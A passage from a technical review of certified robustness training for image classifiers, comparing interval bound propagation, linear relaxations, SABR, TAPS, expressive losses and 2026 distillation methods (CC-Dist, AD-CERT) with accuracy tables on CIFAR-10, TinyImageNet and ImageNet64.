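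The second property is sensitivity, a measure of how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move by an amount δ along the gradient, the IBP bound changes along a series of straight segments. In DeepZ and CROWN, the upper line above an unstable ReLU has the slope u/(u − l), a ratio that itself depends on the weights, and these ratios compound from layer to layer. The final bound is a ratio of two polynomials in δ. For layers of M neurons, the degree can reach

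2 × 3^B × M^(B+1)

where B is the number of ReLU-and-linear blocks after the first. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has B = 1, so the degree can be as high as 60,000. This is a worst-case figure, but such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

Of the five relaxations, only IBP has both a continuous loss and low sensitivity. That fits the results, but five relaxations are a small sample. The two properties also do not predict the full ranking, since hBox did worst on CIFAR-10 although it has low sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues repeated part of the study with other initializations, learning rates, optimizers and weight penalties, and reached the same conclusions.

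In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. In one version the extra width was constant, and in the others it never exceeded that constant but jumped up and down as the weights changed. These discontinuous versions were about equally tight and differed mainly in how often they jumped. At a medium level of looseness, the constant version certified 80.0% of MNIST images, the version with the fewest jumps 81.8% and the version with the most 57.0%, averaged over four runs. Frequent jumps can therefore greatly reduce certified accuracy even when tightness stays about the same. At the lowest level of looseness, all versions were within a percentage point of each other.

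Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), tracked the loss during training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At the start of the ramp-up, when the radius was still small, the linear relaxations had lower losses than IBP, as their tighter bounds would suggest. The loss was 0.85 for the method of Wong and Kolter, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP without the switch to intervals and 1.64 for IBP. By the end of training, IBP had the lowest test error, at 73.19%, compared with 73.91% for Wong and Kolter's method and 75.82% for CROWN-IBP. Lee and colleagues also measured how much the loss varied along each gradient step and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. Throughout training, the loss varied a lot along the gradient for both linear relaxations and little for IBP.

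Their theory attributes this to the slope of the final linear bound with respect to the input image. When the weights change, the slope changes too, which adds to the change in the gradient. IBP uses only constant bounds, so its slope is always zero and adds nothing. Lee and colleagues then designed a relaxation with more slopes set to zero, which kept the bounds fairly tight and the loss smooth. It reached a test error of 70.92%, about two points lower than IBP's. Jovanović and colleagues objected that the theory assumes a continuity that CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox lack, so it cannot explain their results. Both accounts still agree that the obstacle is the shape of the loss.

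Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations one property at a time, using systematic combinations of upper and lower lines, but none outperformed IBP. Keeping CROWN's lower line fixed removes the jump that occurs when it switches between lines, but creates a jump at a different point and makes the bound slightly looser. A further change removes the new jump too, but makes the bound much looser. Both variants did worse than CROWN.

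### What smoothing recovers

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing the loss should help tight relaxations most. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at weights θ with an average over randomly perturbed weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

The averaged loss provably has no jumps, derivatives of every order and shallower local minima. The result depends heavily on the amount of noise. On a three-layer network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

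Computing the exact average would take too much computation, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. PGPE, a method from reinforcement learning, evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite perturbations and estimates the gradient from the differences. It needs no derivative of the bound, but it is computationally heavy, and the main experiments used 256 perturbed networks per step. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages ordinary gradients at only two perturbed points.

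With PGPE, CROWN had the highest certified accuracy of all the relaxations on a three-layer network with a few thousand weights, at both radii on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This reverses the paradox, though partly because PGPE made IBP worse. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, switching from ordinary gradients to PGPE lowered IBP from 37.69% to 34.09% and raised CROWN from 36.72% to 38.95%. At 8/255, CROWN with PGPE reached 22.19%, below the 25.72% of IBP with ordinary gradients.

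RGS made larger networks feasible. The following table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the hybrid method MTL-IBP for comparison.

| Network | Radius | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN, ordinary gradients | CROWN, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 6,800 weights | 2/255 | 37.69% | not given | 36.72% | 41.14% |
| 5 layers, 281,000 weights | 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| 5 layers, 1.25 million weights | 2/255 | not given | 56.36% | not given | 59.34% |
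| 5 layers, 281,000 weights | 8/255 | 29.12% | 29.62% | not given | 25.25% |

On the smaller five-layer network at 2/255, CROWN beat IBP by almost eight points without smoothing, and smoothing added less than two. The paradox therefore does not always hold. It is weakest at small radii, where Lee and colleagues also note that Wong and Kolter's method tends to beat IBP.

The gains from RGS are also weaker evidence about discontinuity than those from PGPE. RGS averages gradients, and the gradients on either side of a jump don't depend on its height, so the average can't account for the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not provably follow the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. RGS may help mainly by avoiding poor local minima.

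At 8/255, smoothing did not make the tighter bound effective. When Balauca and colleagues started from an IBP-trained network instead, CROWN with RGS raised certified accuracy only from 29.12% to 29.25%. They suspect that a large ball makes many more neurons unstable, so the network needs a stronger constraint than CROWN provides.

Training this way takes a lot of compute even for small networks. On CIFAR-10, CROWN with RGS took about 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch for the smaller five-layer network, or roughly 350 GPU-hours for the 160-epoch schedule. IBP needed one hour on a single GPU of the same type, and MTL-IBP a little over three. Most of the extra GPU time comes from CROWN, since adding RGS only doubles the time. Balauca and colleagues considered CNN-7 infeasible for this reason. Their best CIFAR-10 network remains about five points below the 64.41% that MTL-IBP reaches with CNN-7 at 2/255.

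### How interval training constrains the weights

IBP is easy to optimize, but it makes its own demands on the network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured these with propagation tightness, the ratio

τ = radius of the smallest box that contains the true outputs / radius of the IBP box

A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its intervals are far too wide. For example, take two linear layers without ReLUs:

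h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2

z = h1 + h2

If each input can change by up to ε, then h1 and h2 each have a radius of 2ε, and IBP gives z a radius of 4ε. But z equals 2 x1, so its true radius is 2ε and the tightness is 0.5. The input x2 reaches z along two paths with opposite signs, so its contributions cancel in the network, but IBP adds their radii.

IBP is exact for a pair of linear layers only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them have the same sign, so that none cancel. This is a severe restriction. If the pair has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, fixing the signs of the 19 input-output effects in one row and one column determines the signs of the other 81. For example, one output cannot rise with both x1 and x2 while another rises with x1 and falls with x2.

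Setting some weights to zero can avoid this problem. If h1 copies x1 and h2 copies x2, the second layer can compute both the sum and the difference exactly, because only one path connects each input to each output. But this requires width, because each input needs its own hidden neuron. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't help, because it leaves the tightness unchanged.

In a ReLU network, tightness varies from image to image. Mao and colleagues approximated it by using a very small ball around each image, where the network behaves like a linear network with the inactive neurons removed. On a small MNIST network, this approximation was within 0.5% of the exact tightness for radii up to 0.05.

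They then compared training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty, and SABR computes them over a small box around an adversarially perturbed image.

| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Standard | Certified | Tightness at 8/255 | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
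| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the tightest network, IBP, also has the lowest certified accuracy, but at 8/255 the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences mean little.

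CTBENCH extends this comparison to more methods on CNN-7. At the small radii (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10), its ranking by certified accuracy was exactly the reverse of its ranking by tightness, and the best networks had a tightness near 0. At the large radii (0.3 and 8/255), all the networks were much tighter, and networks of similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

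These comparisons change the whole training method, but in the 2023 study Mao and colleagues varied only the box size in SABR, for CNN-7 at 2/255. As they shrank the box from the full ball to 40% of its radius, tightness fell below 0.5, and both standard and certified accuracy rose. So at 2/255, full IBP training constrains the network more than certification requires.

### Why depth hurts and width helps

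Random weights produce very loose intervals. For two linear layers joined by n hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues derived an expected tightness of approximately √(π/(2n)), which is 0.056 for n = 500. Tightness falls further with depth, and for six linear layers of that width the bound on it is 0.056 cubed, or about 0.0002. The result does not depend on the scale of the weights, so the initialization of Shi and colleagues, which keeps the interval width constant from layer to layer, does not change tightness.

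A deeper network therefore needs more correction during training, and the correction uses up capacity. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured certified accuracy on the training images, which indicates how well a network can fit the data under the constraint. Certified training accuracy peaked at 7 layers and then fell. When they increased the width of CNN-7 from half to 16 times the usual size, it kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

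Width also helps by limiting how much boxes grow. Real images vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, so a narrow layer can store them without loss. But a box around an image extends along every pixel direction, and a narrow layer enlarges it. Mao and colleagues analysed a linear layer that compresses high-dimensional data to k numbers and then reconstructs them. For k = 100, their formulas imply that even the best possible box grows about 8-fold and the IBP box about 64-fold. A layer as wide as the input can pass the box on unchanged.

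Widening the network relaxes the constraint, but the gains on test images are small and leave most of the gap to ordinary training. Doubling the width of CNN-7 at 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP, from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. At 8/255, SABR gained 0.83 points but IBP lost 0.19.

### Inactive neurons and shared failures

IBP training also switches neurons off, as Shi and colleagues found. CTBENCH measures the share of neurons that are active on unmodified images, which is 42.99% for an ordinarily trained MNIST network. At the small MNIST radius, Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP and TAPS, another method that combines attacks with intervals, had fewer active neurons than IBP but higher standard and certified accuracy. If inactivity caused the loss of accuracy, these better methods should have had more active neurons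 than IBP. A network can evidently solve an easy task with few active neurons.

At the large MNIST radius, these two methods kept more neurons active than IBP did and had higher standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, no certified training method increased activity at the larger radius, although adversarial training did. Unused capacity therefore plausibly explains part of the accuracy loss at 8/255, but it is a doubtful explanation for the losses at small radii.

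Different methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified MNIST networks succeeded on each of the 10,000 test images and compared the counts with those expected if the failures were independent.

| Radius | Certified by none: observed | Expected | Certified by all six: observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |

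An average network failed on about 163 images at radius 0.1 and 619 at radius 0.3. The images on which all six networks failed make up 57% of those failures at the smaller radius and 73% at the larger one. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that some images are intrinsically hard, and they found the same pattern with other datasets, architectures and verifiers. But all six training methods use interval bounds, so a shared limitation of those bounds could also produce the pattern. Under either explanation, choosing among existing methods can avoid only a minority of the failures at the larger radius.

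### Which functions can be certified exactly?

Interval bounds can come as close as desired to a function's true range, but for some functions they cannot match it exactly. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev (2020) proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates both the function and, through its IBP bounds, the function's true range as closely as desired. The theorem allows a small error, which shrinks as the network grows. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) proved that, as Mao and colleagues summarize it, IBP cannot be precise for functions with points where they are not invertible. The absolute value |x|, which turns around at zero, is a simple example. The usual network for it is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, IBP gives each term a range of 0 to 1 and the sum a range of 0 to 2, although |x| never exceeds 1.

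Linear relaxations that treat each ReLU separately can be exact for more functions, but Baader, Vechev and colleagues (2024) proved that even the tightest relaxation of this kind cannot be exact on any ReLU network that computes certain simple functions of several inputs. The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which computes the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1, shows where the looseness comes from. The best straight line above the ReLU is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 on the network's output. When both inputs are 1, this bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1.

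Neither kind of theorem establishes how accurate a certifiable network can be on real images. The positive result may require an impractically large network, and it does not guarantee that training will find the right weights or that they will work on new images. The negative results concern exact bounds, but certification only requires proving that the margin is above zero, and a complete verifier can split cases until a loose bound becomes tight enough. IBP's 48.51% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is therefore not a mathematical limit.

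### What a better optimizer could change

A better optimizer can help wherever better weights exist for the same network and relaxation. Such weights provably exist for hBox, and the experiments with smoothing suggest that they also exist for CROWN at small radii. On the larger five-layer network at 2/255, CROWN with RGS had a standard accuracy of 72.64%, against 70.60% for MTL-IBP, and its certified accuracy was three points higher. Because both were higher, at least part of the loss in standard accuracy at this radius was avoidable. It is unknown whether CNN-7 would gain as much.

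The sign condition on paths follows from interval arithmetic, so a better optimizer could satisfy it more efficiently but not remove it. Relaxing it requires a wider network, a tighter relaxation, or a training loss that tolerates loose intervals and leaves the rest to the verifier. At 8/255, wider networks and tighter relaxations have helped little so far, and the four-layer network still gets its best certified results with tightness close to 1. Specialized architectures avoid the condition by building the bound into the network. No method can recover images whose ball really contains another class, but nobody has measured how many of the shared failures are such images.

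In practice, researchers have mostly chosen the more tolerant loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still describes tighter relaxations as consistently worse for training than IBP, and reports that all the leading methods now combine interval bounds with adversarial training.

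## How do later methods combine attacks with bounds?

Since 2020, the leading methods have trained on an estimate of the worst-case loss that lies between the attack's lower bound and the interval upper bound. After training, they use branch and bound to prove robustness.

Such an estimate is usually unsound, meaning the true worst-case loss can be higher. The final certificate is still sound, because the verifier takes only the finished weights from training and computes its own bounds over the whole ball. A poor training loss can, however, reduce the number of images that the verifier certifies.

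With an unsound loss, researchers can't tell during training which images are certified. If the IBP loss on an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the lower bound on every margin is positive, so IBP certifies the image. An unsound loss has no such threshold, so researchers have to run the verifier to measure certified accuracy, and verification can take longer than training. For one ImageNet64 network, De Palma measured 3.6 days of training on a single GPU and estimated nine days of verification.

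### COLT and IBP-R: adversarial training that helps the verifier

The early combinations started from adversarial training and tried to make the resulting networks easier to verify. Training on the harmful inputs that an ordinary attack finds does little to tighten the verifier's bounds. COLT, which Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev introduced in 2020, therefore trains one layer after another and attacks the intermediate outputs instead of the input. At each step, the DeepZ relaxation encloses everything that the earlier layers can output for inputs in the ball, and an attack searches this enclosure for the point that most harms the remaining layers. The enclosure also contains points that no input in the ball can produce, so the remaining layers learn to tolerate the relaxation's errors.

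IBP-R, which Alessandro De Palma, Rudy Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the attack on the input and adds a penalty for unstable neurons. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

loss at x_adv + λ × Σ max(0, u) × max(0, −l), summed over all hidden neurons

where l and u are a neuron's IBP bounds and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For an unstable neuron, the product is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU and the line above it. A neuron with bounds of −2 and 2 adds 4 to the sum, one with bounds of −0.5 and 2 adds 1, and a stable neuron adds nothing. Training can lower the penalty by narrowing the intervals or by pushing neurons to one side of zero, and both leave branch and bound with less to do. IBP-R also attacks over a larger ball than the one it aims to certify.

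Both methods worked well only at the small radius. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) collected the best published CIFAR-10 results. In these, the two methods' certified accuracy was eight to nine points above plain IBP's at 2/255 but about seven points below it at 8/255. Researchers therefore had to use a different kind of method for each radius.

### SABR: intervals for a small box

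Müller and colleagues designed SABR to work at both radii. It computes ordinary interval bounds, but only for a small box of radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, around a point that an attack found. If the box would extend outside the ball, SABR moves its centre inwards until it fits. For example, suppose a pixel channel has brightness 100, ε is 8 steps and λ is 0.25, so the small box has radius 2. If the attack raised the channel to 108, SABR moves the centre back to 106 and the box covers 104 to 108.

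For a CIFAR-10 image, SABR's small box with λ = 0.05 is 5% as wide as the ball in each of 3,072 coordinates, so it fills only about one part in 10^3997 of the ball's volume. SABR relies on the attack to put the box where the loss is highest.

Shrinking the box reduces the interval errors more than proportionally. A linear layer multiplies the width of every interval by the same factor, but a ReLU layer shrinks narrow intervals more than wide ones. When intervals are very narrow, almost every neuron is either active and passes its interval on unchanged, or inactive and reduces it to zero. The average width is therefore multiplied by the share of active neurons, about 36% in a SABR-trained network. When intervals are very wide, almost every neuron is unstable and the average width only halves. If these ratios held in all six ReLU layers of CNN-7, the difference would compound to a factor of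 about seven.

Müller and colleagues compared the neurons of three CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255.

| Training method | Active on the unmodified image | Unstable over the whole ball |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.67% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 36.5% | 65.5% |

A network trained with SABR has almost as many active neurons as an adversarially trained one, but about 18 times fewer unstable neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates SABR's advantage, because Müller and colleagues used interval bounds to decide which neurons were unstable, and those bounds are especially loose on the adversarially trained network.

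The SABR loss also conflicts less with standard accuracy than the IBP loss does. Müller and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of each robust loss and the gradient of the standard loss, where 1 means both push the weights in the same direction. The similarity was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP. At 2/255, SABR reached a standard accuracy of 79.24% and a certified accuracy of 62.84%, ahead of both COLT and IBP-R. At 8/255, its certified accuracy of 35.13% was only slightly above IBP's, but its standard accuracy was more than three points higher.

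### TAPS and STAPS: intervals first, then an attack

SABR still uses interval bounds for every layer, so the error in those bounds grows through the whole network. *TAPS* (2023), by Mao, Müller and colleagues, describes a method that stops this growth partway by splitting the network in two. It uses IBP to compute a box around everything the first part can output, then runs a PGD attack to search this box for the point with the highest loss after the second part. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.

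TAPS resembles COLT in attacking inside the network, but it trains both parts of the network together. The attack returns a single point, while the first part of the network outputs a box, and training requires a measure of how the loss changes as the box's edges move. TAPS provides this with a gradient connector, a rule that passes gradients from the attacked point back to the edges. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from a small box in the input.

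TAPS takes much more compute than SABR because it runs a separate attack for each class. In the operation counts that Melis and colleagues give, T is the cost of an ordinary training step, M the number of attack steps, K the number of classes and t the cost of an ordinary step in the first part of the network. SABR costs (M + 2)T, and TAPS costs

2t + K(M + 1)(T − t)

For a ten-class problem with eight attack steps and a split in the middle of the network, this gives 10T for SABR and 46T for TAPS. The extra compute made little difference to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. In CTBENCH, the better of TAPS and STAPS scored 0.6 points above SABR at 2/255 and 0.1 points below it at 8/255.

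### Expressive losses: one adjustable weight

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed that the exact way of mixing attacks and bounds matters less than being able to adjust the mixture. They call a family of losses L_α expressive if it meets three conditions for α between 0 and 1:

- L_0 is the adversarial loss, and L_1 is the loss computed from the verifier's bounds, in practice IBP.
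- L_α always lies between these two losses.
- L_α rises continuously as α rises.

SABR meets the conditions, with λ in the role of α. IBP-R does not, because no value of its λ turns the loss into the IBP loss. To show that even very simple expressive losses work, De Palma and colleagues built three, each using a single attacked image and one set of IBP bounds over the whole ball.

CC-IBP: the loss computed from the margins (1 − α) × (margins at x_adv) + α × (IBP margins)

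MTL-IBP: (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss

Exp-IBP: (adversarial loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α

The table uses a hypothetical image with one rival class. Under attack, the image's margin is 1, which gives a loss of 0.313. The IBP lower bound on the margin is −20, which gives a loss of 20. The table shows the three losses for several values of α, and the part of the MTL-IBP loss that comes from IBP.

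| α | MTL-IBP | Share from IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0% | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.001 | 0.333 | 6% | 0.319 | 0.315 |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 39% | 0.374 | 0.327 |
| 0.1 | 2.282 | 88% | 1.387 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 10.157 | 98% | 9.500 | 2.503 |
| 1 | 20.000 | 100% | 20.000 | 20.000 |

Even at α = 0.01, the IBP loss is large enough to make up two-fifths of the total. The value of α determines how much accuracy under attack is traded for tighter bounds. Suppose a change to the weights would halve the IBP loss from 20 to 10 but raise the adversarial loss from 0.313 to 0.5. This change would raise the MTL-IBP loss by about 0.085 at α = 0.01 and lower it by almost 5 at α = 0.5. It lowers the loss, and so is favored in training, only when α is above about 0.018.

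De Palma and colleagues proved that, when the underlying loss is cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss at the same α. CC-IBP gives less weight to incorrect classes that score far below the correct one under attack, because a large margin over a class at x_adv offsets a poor bound for that class, whereas MTL-IBP still penalizes the poor bound.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the three losses had certified accuracies within 0.4 points of each other. At 2/255, certified accuracy ranged from 61.65% to 63.78%, and Exp-IBP had the lowest certified accuracy but the highest standard accuracy. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, SABR performed similarly to the new losses after De Palma and colleagues tuned its box size themselves. This supports their view that the choice of mixing formula is secondary.

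The evidence that a loss has to be expressive is weaker. In 2021, Jiameng Fan and Wenchao Li tested the MTL-IBP formula with α = 0.5 as a baseline in a COLT-like training procedure, and the IBP verifier certified only 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61% with the same formula, α and verifier. They attribute the difference partly to COLT's staged training and partly to the initialization and penalties of Shi and colleagues, which Fan and Li did not use. An expressive loss is therefore not sufficient, and at small radii it may not be necessary. When De Palma and colleagues retuned the older methods for TinyImageNet, IBP-R had an average certified accuracy of 25.95%, against 26.37% for MTL-IBP and 26.46% for SABR, and the confidence intervals overlapped. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, IBP-R was more than two points behind both.

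### How much interval loss is enough?

As the weight on the interval bounds falls, certified accuracy usually rises and then drops sharply. Müller and colleagues trained SABR networks with λ, which sets the size of the box, between 1 and 0.0125 and tested them on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Standard and attack-tested accuracy rose as the box shrank. Certified accuracy under branch and bound also rose at first, because a more accurate network has more images that a verifier could certify, but then fell because the network had become too hard to verify. When interval bounds served as the verifier, certified accuracy dropped quickly as soon as the box began to shrink, even though training had used the same kind of bounds.

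De Palma and colleagues found broadly the same behaviour for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, though the shape of the curves varied with the radius and the loss. Melis and colleagues found this behaviour on TinyImageNet for their method, AD-CERT, as they lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005.

The best weight depends strongly on the radius. The table below lists the weights De Palma used for the three older methods and those Melis and colleagues used for AD-CERT.

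| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| SABR (λ) | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.004 |
| AD-CERT | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

At 2/255, Exp-IBP needs a larger α than CC-IBP or MTL-IBP, about 0.1, and is extremely sensitive to small changes around that value. The hypothetical image above suggests why its α is larger, since the three methods produce similar losses on that image with different weights: 0.475 for Exp-IBP at α = 0.1, 0.374 for CC-IBP at 0.01 and 0.392 for MTL-IBP at 0.004.

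Branch and bound is less effective at 8/255, so making the network verifiable depends more on training. With a weight of 0.5, the IBP loss dominates, as the example shows. This helps explain why the combined methods improve so little on plain IBP's certified accuracy at the larger radius.

The best weight α also depends on how much compute is available for verification. De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound on ImageNet64 only for networks trained with an α of at least 0.05, because those with a smaller α would have taken too long to verify. They suspected that lower values would do better, and when De Palma later reduced the α of CC-IBP to 0.005 on this dataset, both standard and certified accuracy rose.

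### A closer estimate is not always a better one

SABR and TAPS are both designed to estimate the worst-case loss more precisely, on the assumption that more precise estimates lead to better networks. De Palma and colleagues tested this assumption for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They trained on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and held back the rest for validation. They could not compute the true worst-case loss, so they used an upper bound obtained by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class on 100 validation images. For each value of α, they compared the training loss with this bound.

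The best network, meaning the one with the lowest sum of the ordinary loss and the branch-and-bound loss, was often not the one whose training loss came closest to the reference. At 2/255, the best networks had training losses above the reference. Because the reference can't be lower than the true worst-case loss, these training losses were overestimates, and a more accurate estimate would have given a worse network. At 8/255, the best networks had training losses below the reference. This is harder to interpret because the true loss is also below the reference and may be close to the training loss.

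A training loss must therefore both estimate the worst case and push the network towards weights that the verifier can handle. At 2/255, an overestimate seems to do the latter better. The test used only one architecture and 100 images for the reference, so it shows that the assumption can fail but not how often.

### CC-Dist: learning from a teacher's features

Even with a well-chosen α, certifiable networks are less accurate than adversarially trained ones. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network to guide the training of a certifiable one. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Here the teacher is an adversarially trained CNN-7, and the student has the same architecture but also trains with interval bounds.

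De Palma's CC-Dist, from February 2026, matches features, which are the values that enter the last linear layer. Let t_i be a feature of the teacher on the unmodified image, s_i the same feature of the student on the attacked image, and l_i and u_i the student's IBP bounds on it. CC-Dist first moves the bounds towards the attacked value:

lower_i = (1 − α) s_i + α l_i

upper_i = (1 − α) s_i + α u_i

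It then adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss:

CC-IBP loss + (5/w) × Σ max[ (lower_i − t_i)², (upper_i − t_i)² ], summed over all w features

Suppose a feature is 2 in the teacher and 1.5 in the attacked student, with IBP bounds of 0 and 10. At α = 0.01, the adjusted range is 1.485 to 1.585 and the feature adds 0.27 to the sum, so the student mostly learns to match the teacher under attack. At α = 0.5, the range is 0.75 to 5.75 and the feature adds 14.1, so the student mostly learns to tighten its bounds around the teacher's value.

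De Palma trained CC-Dist and CC-IBP six times each with the same code. The table gives the averages.

| Dataset and radius | Standard: CC-IBP | CC-Dist | Certified: CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

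The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, except for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Distillation also raised the standard accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R by 1.4 to 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, so the benefit does not depend on CC-IBP. At 8/255, it did not clearly improve SABR or MTL-IBP.

The teacher must be robust. With an ordinarily trained teacher at 2/255, the student's certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, which is lower than without any teacher. A more accurate teacher does not always help. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a larger residual network whose standard accuracy was almost four points above that of the CNN-7 teacher, but its student's certified accuracy was 26.09%, compared with 27.40% with the CNN-7 teacher. The larger teacher trained for 30 epochs instead of 100, so longer training might change this result.

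### AD-CERT: learning from a teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, matches the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the classes. It replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP with a distillation term:

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α × IBP loss

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move further apart. The teacher classifies the unmodified image, and the student is trained to give the same probabilities for the attacked image. The teacher does not affect the interval part of the loss.

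Melis and colleagues proved that the distillation term gives the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. An ordinary label assigns 100% to the correct class, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margin. If the teacher gives 90% to "cat" and 9% to "dog", the target margin between them is log(0.90/0.09), or about 2.3. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP. AD-CERT is not an expressive loss in the formal sense, because the distillation term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

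The teacher's robustness carries over only if the student is trained on attacked images. Melis and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 without the IBP term. The teacher's accuracy under attack was 72.41%. A student trained to match the teacher only on unmodified images reached 30.72%, while one trained to match it on attacked images reached 73.62%.

### What students keep of their teachers

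Both methods transfer only part of the teacher's standard accuracy, especially at 8/255.

| Method, dataset and radius | Standard: teacher | Student | Attack-tested: teacher | Student | Certified: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| AD-CERT, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
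| CC-Dist, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 81.55% | 73.26% | 70.71% | 64.60% |
| CC-Dist, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 55.13% | 41.62% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| CC-Dist, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 43.78% | 34.17% | 32.30% | 27.88% |
| CC-Dist, ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 28.17% | 25.34% | 17.87% | 13.96% |

At 8/255, the AD-CERT student's verification gap is only 0.85 points, so even a perfect verifier could add no more than that to its certified accuracy. The student's standard accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's, and only a different network could make up that difference.

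The teachers themselves are mostly impossible to certify, except on TinyImageNet. De Palma ran branch and bound on the first 500 test images of each dataset and certified 17.4% for the TinyImageNet teacher, 1.2% for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255, and none for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 or the ImageNet64 teacher. The first 500 images are not representative, since the ImageNet64 student had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on them and 13.96% on the full set. Melis and colleagues estimated the certified accuracy of their own TinyImageNet teacher at roughly zero, based only on the verifier failing on ten images, but a sample that small could miss a share as large as 17.4%.

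### Features or probabilities?

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist using the same teacher, training code and verifier for both.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard | Attack-tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
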